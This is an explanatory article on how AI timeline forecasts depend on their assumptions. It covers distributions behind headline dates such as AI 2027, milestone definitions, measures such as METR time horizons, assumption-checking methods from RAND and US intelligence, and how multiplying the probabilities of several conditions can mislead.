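# How AI forecasts depend on their assumptions, and how far one failed condition moves the date

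## Point estimates, conditions and milestones

AI timeline forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a defined level of ability, such as writing all of a company's software or outdoing human experts at nearly every mental task. Forecasters draw on trends in computing power, test scores and company revenue, on surveys of researchers, and on their own judgement. Most people remember the resulting forecast as a year, but that year holds only under certain conditions, such as computing power continuing to grow or AI starting to speed up AI research. If a condition fails or turns out better than the forecaster assumed, the year moves, and working out how far requires knowing what the year originally meant.

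In April 2025, the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project released *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI agents take over coding in 2027, AI research speeds up sharply, and superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) follows about a year later. The authors wrote in their first footnote that the scenario showed "something like our mode", meaning roughly the single most likely year, and that their median date was somewhat later. Many readers mistook the year in the title for the authors' central estimate.

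Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of 2027 when the writing began but had moved to 2028 by publication. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists 2031 for Eli Lifland, who specialised in the timelines modelling. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, explained in the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would be annoying. He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning events had roughly a one in five chance of going at least that quickly. Lifland similarly said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that moving the whole plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

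### The distribution behind a date

A forecast of this kind is a probability distribution. The forecaster divides 100% probability among the possible arrival dates and "never". The figures below are invented, but the shape of the distribution is typical.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
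| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| 2031–2040 | 25% | 78% |
| 2041–2100 | 12% | 90% |
| Never | 10% | |

The mode, the most likely single year, is 2027. The median is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. There is no mean date, because an average that includes "never" is infinite. Excluding the 10% chance of "never" and spreading the probability for each longer period evenly across its years gives a mean of about 2036. Someone with these beliefs could therefore truthfully give 2027, 2030 or 2036 as their forecast.

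The mean also depends heavily on when the last period ends. Ending that period in 2200 instead of 2100 would make the mean nearly seven years later without changing the mode or median, which is a good reason to prefer medians. But medians also depend on the probability assigned to "never". Among the cases where the milestone arrives, the median here is the end of 2029, slightly earlier than the overall median. With 40% on "never", the gap would be much larger, and with more than 50% there would be no overall median date.

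Real forecasts can be more lopsided than this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Lifland gave the full automation of coding a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. His median was about two and a half years after his early date and almost 41 years before his late one. (All three authors have since shortened their forecasts.) Even Kokotajlo, whose forecasts are usually the earliest in the group, gave a 6% chance in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do almost everything, would still not exist in 2050.

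Some forecasts give a date without a clear probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that some statements by the AI company Anthropic sound like a prediction that AGI by then is more likely than not, while others don't. It's hard to say what would count as revising such a forecast.

A timelines model has many uncertain inputs and is usually run as a Monte Carlo simulation, in which the computer draws a value for every input from its range, calculates a date, and repeats this many times. The model's median is the median of those dates. A quicker method sets every input to its own median and runs the model once. The resulting date can be mistaken for the model's median, but the two can differ substantially, as the AI Futures Project warned.

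When the project released a new model in December 2025, the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post compared the old mode with the new model's single run on median inputs. The articles presented the result as Kokotajlo's view, although the website's default inputs were Lifland's. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The project conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

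A scenario can also end too early if its writer always chooses the likeliest next event and delays are skewed towards the long side, as a commenter pointed out in the LessWrong discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* Suppose a project has ten steps in a row, and each takes one month with probability 75% and twelve months with probability 25%. One month is the most likely duration for every step, so a story built that way ends after ten months. The chance of that is under 6%, while the most likely total, which is also the median, is 32 months. One of AI 2027's authors replied that by "mode" they had meant the most likely year. That answers the objection for the title, but the plot is harder to defend. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to avoid a story with too few surprises and probably hadn't gone far enough.

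### Kinds of condition

People use the word "assumption" loosely in this field, and the consequences of a failure depend on which sort they have in mind.

If a necessary condition fails, the milestone misses the stated date, however well everything else goes. Other conditions affect only the speed of progress. For example, if a leading company's computing power grows more slowly than a forecaster expected, research continues but the milestone arrives later, while faster growth brings it forward. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model update, lower projections for computing power and staff pushed the forecast date for coding automation back by about a year.

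A failed condition that only delays a milestone can still decide whether it arrives by a given deadline. For example, a slowdown in computing power may push back a median forecast of 2035 by only some months, but it could decide whether the milestone arrives by the end of 2027.

The forecast itself can also be conditional. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave their November 2026 dates "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If governments or companies do slow AI down on purpose, the forecast no longer applies, so it is neither right nor wrong. To predict when the milestone will actually arrive, readers have to add their own estimate of how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last.

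Forecasters can be unclear about this even among themselves. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters' supporting documents had implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, while some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. They decided to forecast what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their earlier medians therefore mix answers to two questions, so small differences between them and the later medians deserve little weight.

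A condition can be necessary for reaching a milestone by 2028 without being necessary for reaching it at all. For example, scaling up today's training methods might be the only route to automated AI research open before 2028. If scaling stalls, a forecaster should remove the probability from 2027 and 2028 and reassign most of it to later years rather than to "never", because researchers may find another method in 2031 or 2040.

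In December 2025, Kokotajlo named the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, as one of two limitations of current AI that he found especially plausible. The other was the large amount of data that AI needs to learn. But he was not sure that AI needs to overcome either one to automate AI research. Very large file systems that hold an AI's working notes, frequent retraining and lessons pooled from every deployed copy might be enough. He expected breakthroughs on these limitations to come soon after AI had dramatically sped up research. If these substitutes are enough, a lack of human-like continual learning in 2027 would not delay the automation of AI research; otherwise, automation would have to wait for the breakthrough, which he thought might be only a few years away.

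The same caution applies to lists of what a forecast "needs". Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* sets out four requirements for the AI 2027 timeline:

- AI has to speed up its own development enormously, by a factor of 2,500 at the end of the scenario.
- Its uneven abilities have to smooth out.
- Nearly all the progress has to happen inside the laboratories, without slow feedback from real-world use.
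- People have to build the tools that start this loop without much help from AI.

These are requirements for a short timeline, and the one about feedback may not hold. Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, goes back 20 years and has improved through patient testing on real streets, where the team found problems such as idle cars honking at one another all night in a car park. If AI needs that kind of experience in every profession, superintelligence by 2028 looks very unlikely, but the chance of it by 2050 may hardly change.

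### Which milestone

When his AXRP interviewer asked why superhuman AI would come in 2027, Lifland first asked which kind of superhuman AI the interviewer meant. The AI Futures Project avoids the term "AGI" in its models and uses narrower milestones. The three that matter most come in order of difficulty.

| Milestone | Plain meaning | Test in the project's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Using 5% of the company's computing power, it does as much coding alone as the human coders would without AI |
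| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | It passes the AC test and, using 1% of the computing power, chooses research as well as a staff made up of researchers as good as the company's best |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |

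SAR differs from AC in requiring research taste, the skill of setting directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. TED-AI extends the requirement from AI research to cognitive work in general. The model's developers describe its translation from research ability to general ability as very rough, so its TED-AI dates deserve less trust than its AC dates.

These milestones also differ from the main one in the project's original forecast of April 2025, the "superhuman coder". That system had to be equivalent to 30 copies of every engineer, each as good as the company's best and working 30 times as fast. AC has a weaker efficiency requirement, so the difference between a superhuman coder date forecast in 2025 and an AC date forecast in 2026 reflects the change of definition as well as any change of mind.

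The choice of milestone can matter more than the choice of forecaster. Lifland's medians in April 2025 were 2030 for the superhuman coder and 2031 for TED-AI. In November 2026 he and his colleagues judged that SAR would probably arrive during 2027, while their estimates for TED-AI before 2028 ran from 35% to 65%. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, forecasts yet another event, as its title shows. Definitions made the most extreme difference in a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites. The median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. The two events sound nearly alike, and 69 years separate the answers. (The project also cites this survey as a sign that most experts have not thought hard about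 the question, which seems fair.)

### What forecasters measure on the way

No one can yet observe SAR or TED-AI, so forecasters follow quantities they can estimate now and project them forward.

Time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR times human experts on tasks that take from seconds to many hours, then finds the length at which a given model succeeds, for example, half the time. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that METR tested in late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. A horizon is also not a milestone such as AGI. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected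 that many people had read METR's original study as confirming AGI within five years, though the study had little bearing on AGI. Forecasters still dispute what horizon would correspond to AC and how the trend will change.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* calculates effective compute by taking physical FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations available for training, and adjusting it for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the operations, each operation counts as two.

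The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI. The AI Futures Model links it to effective compute by a simple formula:

ECI = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(effective compute)

Here *a* and *b* are constants, so every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. A steady rise in the score therefore means that effective compute is growing exponentially. In August 2026 the project set the current frontier at 161 points and the growth rate at 15 points a year.

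Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. A value of 1 means no help, which is why the project extrapolates uplift minus one. A METR study estimated uplift at between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this range was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's internal survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. Kokotajlo settled on 2 in August.

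AI-attributable acceleration is the factor by which AI speeds up overall AI progress, compared with the historical rate. It is much harder to raise than coding uplift, because progress also depends on data and chips for experiments, not just engineers' time. *When Decades Become Days* points out that making staff five times as productive speeds up progress by much less than five times.

METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, gives figures for individual productivity and company-wide progress. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR regarded the productivity figures as very weak evidence, partly because staff had answered with little effort.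 Over the year since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of this acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty. That share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits Lifland and colleagues' estimate of a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so even this number may overstate the real gain.

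## Writing a forecast as a set of stated conditions

Suppose a forecaster expects AC to arrive by the end of 2028. The date alone doesn't show which trends she is relying on, or what she would do if one stalled. She can fix this by writing down the conditions behind the date in enough detail for someone else to check them. The example below uses invented figures to keep the sums easy.

### From a date to a list

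The forecaster first has to define the milestone and the test for it. No company is likely to choose in public between its human software engineers and its coding AI, and only the company has the data for the stricter test on 5% of its computing power. So the forecaster has to decide who judges, what evidence they use, and whether a system that exists only inside a company counts. In this example, such a system counts, and a panel named in advance decides by June 2029 whether the milestone has been reached.

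She then works backward from AC's arrival. To do all of a company's coding, AI has to be able to complete very long tasks. That requires further progress, which requires chips and the freedom to use them. She asks of each candidate condition whether AC could still arrive by the end of 2028 if that condition were false.

If one particular company goes bankrupt, another can build AC, so that company's survival doesn't belong on the list. If METR stops publishing time horizons, AC can still arrive, although the forecast becomes harder to check. It's less clear whether human-like continual learning belongs on the list, because AI may manage with substitutes. Slower growth in computing power wouldn't rule out AC by 2028, but it would make it much less likely, so the assumption that growth won't slow stays on the list as load-bearing. A list of only necessary conditions would leave that assumption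 out and miss much of what could move the date.

Policy Horizons Canada (2018), a government foresight unit, reports that workshop groups easily produce many assumptions but struggle to pick out the central ones. Forecasters can do much of that sorting by asking whether the milestone could still arrive if a given assumption failed.

Each surviving condition needs a date and a measurement so that it can turn out false. "Compute keeps growing" could describe almost any future, so a forecaster might instead write "the company's computing power for AI research at least doubles in 2027 and again in 2028."

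Once a forecaster has chosen the starting point, the threshold and the date, she can't choose the doubling time freely. Suppose the best model has a 50% time horizon of 60 hours at the end of 2026, and AC requires 1,920 hours, or about a year of one person's work. That is 32 times as long, or five doublings, so reaching AC by the end of 2028 requires a doubling every 4.8 months. She also needs test tasks that long, or a substitute measure if nobody builds them.

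### Which conditions depend on which

The conditions affect one another. A long pause would probably slow chip purchases, and fewer chips would slow the growth of time horizons. In a dependency graph, each condition is a box, and an arrow runs from one box to another if the first condition affects the probability of the second. The forecaster then estimates each condition's probability, assuming that the conditions with arrows leading into it hold.

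AI that helps researchers speeds up progress, which produces AI that helps them more, so the arrows in the drawing form a loop. Giving each box a date removes the loop, because coding uplift in 2027 can affect the trend in 2028 but not the other way round. Conditions can also share a cause that isn't on the list. For example, a credit crunch could cut spending on both chips and researchers. If a shared cause seems likely enough to matter, it should have its own box.

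The table below gives the full example. The second column contains the arrows, and the fallback column describes how AC might still arrive on time, or soon after, if the condition fails.

| Condition | Depends on | Chance if those hold | Fallback route | Delay if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **No long pause:** at least one leading company spends 21 of the 24 months to December 2028 training and using its most capable models | Nothing else listed | 90% | Small experiments continue, and companies catch up quickly afterwards | |
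| **Compute growth:** that company's computing power for AI research at least doubles in 2027 and again in 2028 | No long pause | 90% | Better algorithms get more from each chip | |
| **Measured trend:** the 50% time horizon on METR's tasks reaches 1,920 hours by December 2028 | No long pause, compute growth | 70% | AC turns out to need a shorter horizon | |
| **Real work:** the horizon on the company's own coding tasks is no shorter than on METR's | Measured trend | 60% | The company reorganises its coding into well-specified tasks that resemble the tests | |
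| **Threshold:** AI with a 1,920-hour horizon on real work can do all the coding the human engineers would do without AI | Real work | 60% | Developers train the AI on whatever it still can't do | |
| **Running cost:** the AI does that coding on 5% of the company's computing power | Compute growth | 80% | Cheaper models do the routine coding | |

If companies keep the measured trend going by training heavily on tasks like METR's, that training also makes the measure less likely to reflect ordinary coding. The 60% has to account for this possibility.

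Multiplying the third column would not give the probability of AC by 2028, since the fallback routes can also lead there.

The last column is blank because "fails" is too vague. A horizon that reaches 1,900 hours and one stuck at 100 both fail the condition. To fill a cell, the forecaster picks a definite failure, such as a doubling time of eight months, recalculates the median date and subtracts the original one. Conditions further along the arrows should change in response to the failure, while unrelated ones stay fixed. The delay for a long pause then includes the effect of chips that nobody bought during it, and the compute row covers only slowdowns that happen without a pause. She should do the same for a condition that turns out better than assumed, recording how much earlier the date becomes.

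### Assumption-Based Planning

RAND, an American research organisation, developed a similar procedure for military plans. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes how it grew out of work for the US Army, whose planners were extrapolating trends up to 30 years ahead. When the Cold War ended, a single future extrapolated from the past became hard to defend. The RAND team instead took the Army's draft doctrine and worked out what would have to be true for it to make sense.

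*Assumption-Based Planning* defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans. An assumption is important if its negation would force significant changes to those plans. Dewar's 2002 book of the same name calls such assumptions "load-bearing", since "important" could also describe something an organisation merely cares about. The US Army cared a great deal about fighting alongside allies and spent heavily on preparing for it, but the assumption that it would have allies was not load-bearing, because its operations would have stayed the same if it had fought alone. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective was load-bearing, because the Army's doctrine would have been in serious trouble if they were not.

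An assumption is vulnerable if something plausible could break it within the planning period. To find such events, the team asked 16 experts to imagine waking after 30 years' sleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. They had to work out the Army's new role by asking ten yes-or-no questions. An expert who asked whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman was showing that they thought this could change. The experts saw one another's questions and revised their own over three rounds, and 14 of them completed all three. The team then compared the questions with a list of 23 assumptions and kept four of the assumptions for the next step, pairing each with a change that could break it.

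The method has three more parts, which planners can take in any order:

- A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in an assumption's vulnerability.
- A shaping action tries to control whether the assumption holds.
- A hedging action prepares for its failure.

Dewar explains the last two with the example of driving to a restaurant in an unreliable car. Taking the car to a garage is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour beforehand whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action.

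A software company might plan its hiring around AC by the end of 2028. Repeated delays to large data centres would be a signpost for the compute condition. The company can't do much to speed up construction, though an AI developer could shape the outcome by securing electricity early. The software company could hedge by continuing to train some junior engineers.

To use this method, forecasters need to add a probability for each condition and an estimate of how far its failure would move the date. Dewar and colleagues concentrate on what could happen rather than what will, so they treat an assumption as vulnerable if a threat to it is plausible. They use probability mainly to shorten a list that has grown too long. That suits an army that has to prepare for unlikely events.

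### Where assumptions hide

Of the Army's 23 assumptions, 15 were explicit and eight were implicit. Dewar and colleagues list nine of them as examples and judge that, in retrospect, only the implicit ones among those nine were arguably important. The sample is small, but it is a good reason to look beyond the assumptions a forecaster has written down.

A forecasting question can contain an assumption. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a training manual for American military intelligence analysts, gives the example "When China launches rockets into Taiwan, will the Taiwanese government collapse?" An analyst who considers only whether the government would collapse has already assumed that China will launch the rockets. Similarly, "When will AC arrive?" leaves out the possibility that it never will.

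The milestone's definition can also supply conditions. The AC test allows just 5% of the company's computing power, so an AI that can do every coding task but needs ten times that much doesn't pass. The AC list therefore needs a condition on the computing power used to run the AI, which someone thinking only about ability could easily leave out.

Dewar and colleagues recommend looking for statements that express a choice. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is uninformative, because no army would aim to produce bad ones. A decision to stress offensive operations is more useful, since an army could sensibly choose defence, and the choice must rest on some belief about the world. In a timelines forecast, deciding which years to fit a trend to is the same kind of choice. A forecaster who uses only recent data assumes that the recent pace will last, while one who uses a longer series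 assumes that the older, slower years are still relevant.

Readers can also find assumptions in what a plan leaves out. The Army's doctrine relied on long-range weapons but didn't discuss what to do if they didn't work. Some assumptions go unmentioned because they are awkward to raise, such as that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years. An AI company's forecast of its own progress might leave out the assumption that investors will keep funding it.

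Planning can also create assumptions that weren't there at the start. Dewar describes a company that responds to a competitor by rebuilding its factories, and then needs stable interest rates for three years. The fallback column in the AC table has the same problem. For example, "Better algorithms get more from each chip" depends on researchers still having enough chips to test them.

Outsiders are good at noticing what insiders take for granted. Dewar suggests giving them the list of load-bearing assumptions with a note that these are all the planners could think of, which invites them to add others.

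*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, is unusually open about a background assumption. Its analysis largely assumes that investment, scaling and improvement will continue, even if the rates vary. The report lists a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation as things that could end this, but it does not develop that scenario in detail. To revise a date, a reader would still need to know how likely each of these is and how long a delay it would cause.

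### The Key Assumptions Check

American intelligence agencies have a shorter technique for the same problem, called the Key Assumptions Check. It is among the most common structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods that make an analyst's reasoning visible and open to challenge. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* is a manual of these techniques. According to the National Academies, former intelligence officers devised most of them, partly to counter people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe.

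Writing a forecast as a set of stated conditions has a precedent in "linchpin analysis", which Douglas MacEachin promoted as a senior manager at the CIA. Analysts had to state the assumptions their argument depended on. MacEachin called these assumptions linchpins because many colleagues disliked academic terms such as "hypotheses", according to *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023).

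The online summary *Key Assumptions Check* describes a way to test the premises behind a conclusion. Analysts write down their current conclusion and list every premise it needs, stated or unstated. They challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it holds under all conditions. Then they cut the list to the premises that must be true and consider what information would undermine them. The summary's example is the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, where the initial working assumption was that there was one attacker, but there were two.

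For AC by 2028, the conclusion is the date and the premises are the rows of the table. One question in the check is whether an assumption could have been true in the past but be less so now, which is a good question for the real-work row. A horizon measured on short, self-contained tasks may have matched ordinary coding fairly well when AI could only do short tasks, but may match it badly once the work takes months and involves other people. Another question is whether the conclusion would change significantly if the assumption proved wrong, which is the test of a load-bearing assumption.

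The check is quicker than Assumption-Based Planning and needs no workshop. It produces a shorter list and some warning signs, but the forecaster still has to supply the dependencies and the numbers.

### Whether these techniques improve judgement

US intelligence agencies made more use of structured techniques after their failure over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. RAND quotes the Senate Intelligence Committee's finding that most of the major judgements in the main intelligence estimate on those weapons were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reporting. There is little direct evidence that checking assumptions helps, though it seems plausible that it would have helped in this case.

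In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce found no agency that routinely measured how these techniques affected its analysis. The few relevant studies gave mixed results. In 2000, the Joint Military Intelligence College reported that structured testing of hypotheses markedly improved accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. In 2004, the Mitre Corporation found that comparing several explanations against the same evidence reduced confirmation bias only among people without a professional intelligence background. Other studies found that appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view they already preferred.

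Artner and colleagues also reviewed a small sample of intelligence publications. The minority that used structured techniques considered a broader range of outcomes, though their logic wasn't always clear. The analysts who chose to use a technique may already have been more open-minded, and considering a broader range of outcomes doesn't necessarily make a forecast more accurate. None of these results shows the effect of the Key Assumptions Check on its own.

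The evidence for Assumption-Based Planning is mostly anecdotal. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans, in late 2000, appeared to depend on the economic boom continuing. The head of planning seemed taken aback when the RAND team pointed this out, and agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished doing so, which left the company less surprised than it might have been but not fully prepared. Dewar and colleagues accept that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works. Their more general test is the weak one of whether planners themselves consider the method useful.

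Artner and colleagues cite two experiments in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book in which developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Defenders of the techniques reply that intelligence agencies use scenarios to outline possible futures, not to predict. That defense doesn't cover forecasts that give a date for AC, because those are predictions.

A list of conditions may do similar harm if six ways to fail seem more likely just because they are written down. The forecaster can guard against this by recording her overall probability before she makes the list. If the number falls sharply afterwards, she should be able to name the condition that changed her mind. The better-supported reason for making the list is that it lets other people see where they disagree, and lets everyone see later which condition was wrong.

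### What a list can miss

There is no way to know that a list is complete. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on repetition, starting each round of planning from the previous list. They also advise against trimming the list early. Planners once thought the military threat to Western Europe was unlikely to disappear, so they could easily have dropped that possibility from a long list, but the threat did disappear.

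A forecaster can add a condition that nothing else goes wrong. Second Thoughts did this for AI 2027, with a "bonus fifth assumption" that no unexpected obstacle, missing ability or major geopolitical disruption gets in the way. This acknowledges that the list is incomplete, but it's hard to give such a condition a probability. It can also count the same setbacks twice, because a trend measured over several years already includes the ordinary setbacks of those years. The extra condition should therefore cover only surprises that are larger or of a different kind. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had included terms for unexpected delays in their model, and Second Thoughts said it was unclear whether these were large enough.

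How the forecaster splits the conditions also affects how many of them fail. The AC table has separate rows for the measured trend, real work and the threshold. She could replace all three with the single condition that, by the end of 2028, AI can handle real-work tasks of the length AC requires. Suppose the horizon doubles only every eight months and reaches 480 hours instead of 1,920, but AC turns out to require only 480 hours on real work. The trend condition in the table fails, but the combined condition holds and AC can still arrive on time. She could also split the trend into data, algorithms and researchers. The table would then have more rows that could fail, but the forecast would be no less likely to come true.

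Counting the rows on a subject can also mislead readers about its importance. The table has only one row on a pause and four on the AI's ability or running cost, but that doesn't make a pause a small risk. Splitting a condition makes sense only when its parts rest on different evidence or would cause different delays. The real-work and threshold rows are separate because they rest on different evidence. A company could check the first next month on a sample of its own coding tasks, but nobody can fully check the second until AI with a 1,920-hour horizon exists.

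## Multiplying the probabilities of several conditions

Every condition in the AC table is more likely than not, yet the chance that all six hold is only about 16%. That figure comes from the chain rule of probability. For three conditions A, B and C, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

To find the probability that all the conditions hold, the forecaster multiplies the probability of the first by the probability of each later one, assuming the earlier ones hold. This works whether or not the conditions affect one another. The percentages in the AC table already assume that the conditions they depend on hold, so the forecaster can multiply them as they are: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.163.

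She could take the conditions in any order, but the percentages would change. She gives "no long pause" 90% when it comes first. If it came after the condition about the measured trend, she would give it nearly 100%, because the time horizon would be very unlikely to reach 1,920 hours if the leading companies had all stopped for months.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives a small result. Ten steps at 60% each come to 0.6%. If a critic persuades the forecaster that one of the ten is certain, the result rises only to 1%, and if the critic does so for five of them, it rises to about 8%. Disputing the steps one at a time therefore rarely changes the conclusion. It matters more whether the forecaster needed ten steps, and whether 60% was too low for most of them.

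### Ten steps to transformative AGI

In 2023, the foundation Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest, and one of its questions was how likely AGI was by January 2043. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, put the probability at 0.4%. Both still thought that AGI of this kind was rather likely by 2100, and Sanders worked at OpenAI.

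Their estimate is low partly because the milestone is demanding. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took "human cost" to mean $25 an hour, including any robot bodies, and required the systems to be in large-scale use by 2043. An AI as clever as a person but too expensive for most work would not count.

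| Step | Probability if the earlier steps succeed | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
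| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI doesn't cause a delay itself, for example by advising caution | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The running-cost step lowers the combined probability most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated how much computation a human brain performs and gave an 80% chance that AGI would need between a ten-thousandth of that and 10,000 times as much. They judged current hardware to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and expected it to improve at most 100-fold within 15 years. Hardware would then still be about 1,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, so this condition would hold only if AGI needed less than about a thousandth of the brain's computation. On a bell curve with their 80%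 range, the chance of that is about 17%, close to their estimate of 16%.

Treating the algorithms condition as certain to be met raises the final probability from 0.4% to 0.7%. Doing the same for running cost alone raises it to 2.5%, and treating both running cost and fast learning as certain raises it to 6%. Passing 10% this way requires treating all three as certain. The final probability would also reach 10% if the ten steps averaged 79%, and it would reach the judges' upper figure of 45% if they averaged 92%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the probabilities needed to exceed 10% looked unreasonably high.

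Changing the milestone has a bigger effect than most of these concessions. TED-AI, for instance, has to be able to automate remote jobs with a large technology company's resources, so it doesn't need robots, mass production or a price of $25 an hour. Without those three rows, multiplying the remaining probabilities gives about 9%. The comparison is rough, since TED-AI still needs computers to run on, but it shows that the 0.4% figure is of little use for judging the forecasts of AC or TED-AI.

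Progress in AI since the essay appeared in 2023 bears most directly on its first step, which it put at 60%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defended that estimate partly by pointing to tasks that AI still couldn't do reliably, such as driving. They listed 31 predictions of self-driving cars and graded 27 as overoptimistic, although eight of the 31 came from Tesla's chief executive. Anyone revising the estimate would look at how driverless cars have done since then and at the growth in time horizons. Longer horizons are good evidence of better algorithms, but they provide little evidence about learning physical skills. Even if the first step were certain, the total would be no higher than 0.7% with the other steps unchanged.

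The falling price of a given level of AI performance bears on the third step, so it could matter more. Construction of chip factories and power plants bears on the fifth, and new laws bear on the sixth. The probability of avoiding a derailing war changes slowly. If the risk were spread evenly over 20 years, three years without such a war would raise that probability only from 70% to about 74%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

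Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already raised this as a general objection to such estimates in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as his example. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall.

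By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that 2% may have been a reasonable forecast at the outset, since many people were surprised. The more likely error was assuming that Trump, after passing four stages, would still have only a 50% chance of passing the next.

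An invented example shows how large this error can be. Suppose a candidate is either strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance, and nobody knows which. The chance of passing any one stage is 50%, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But a candidate who passes the first stage is probably strong, so the chance of passing the second is 82%, and a candidate who passes the first three has about a 90% chance of passing the fourth. Multiplying these conditional chances across all six stages gives 27%, which is 17 times the naive result, even though 50% is correct for each stage considered alone.

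Forecasters who know the rule can still make this mistake. They have to imagine a surprising success and revise their beliefs as much as they would if it had happened, but Arbital suggests that people revise much less for an imagined success than for a real one.

People also avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. If ten steps each have an 80% chance and a cautious forecaster gives each one 70%, the product falls from 11% to 3%. To match the prediction markets in March 2016, a forecaster needed something like 80% for Trump winning enough delegates and 90% for him then getting through the party convention. Both might have sounded overconfident. A forecaster who wants a low answer can also keep adding stages.

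Some stages are optional too. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid Silver's sixth, a fight at the convention. Similarly, the fallback routes in the AC example can lead to AC even if a condition fails. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance of AC by the end of 2028 if at least one of the six conditions fails. At least one fails in 84% of cases, so the fallback routes add almost 13 percentage points, raising the chance of AC from 16% to 29%.

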